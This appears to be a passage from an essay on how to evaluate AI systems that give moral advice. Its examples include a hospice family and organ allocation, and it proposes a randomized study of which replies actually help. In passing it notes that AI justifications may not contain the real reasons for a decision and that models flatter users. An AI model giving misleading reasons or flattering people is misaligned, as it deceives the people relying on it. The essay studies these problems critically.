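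The text of a response isn't enough when a hospice wants families to talk to the model directly, because the hospice then needs to predict replies that nobody has read. A model that gives good advice for the wrong reasons is more likely to give bad advice in an unusual case. The text is even less adequate when a system will make decisions itself, such as who receives an organ transplant. A patient who asks why someone else got the organ also needs the real reasons for the decision, and a well-written justification may not contain them.

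### What happens to the person

Even a person who cares only about the advice in a response should care how it affects the people who receive it, which graders rarely know.

Some evidence, including Cheng and colleagues' finding on flattery, suggests that moral advice from machines changes what people do. Libert and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that people accept such influence. They also use one of the three, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), to show that models' verdicts on a dilemma vary between runs. Two people with the same problem could therefore receive opposite advice and both follow it.

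These findings show influence, which is easier to measure than benefit. To learn whether reply A or reply B helps more, researchers could randomly give people in the daughter's position one type of reply or the other and speak to them again a month later. Chance events that might make one family's conversation go badly, such as the father sleeping poorly the night before, would tend to even out across hundreds of families.

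The study would have to be large. Suppose 60% of people who got one type of reply later said it had helped, compared with 70% of people who got the other type. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A model judge can compare thousands of replies in the time researchers would need to recruit the first few families.

Researchers would also have to choose what to measure. The daughter's satisfaction is the easiest to ask about, but she may be grateful for advice that spared her a painful conversation her father wanted to have. The father's distress seems a better measure, but it would probably be very low if she followed reply C, which advised her to sedate him secretly.
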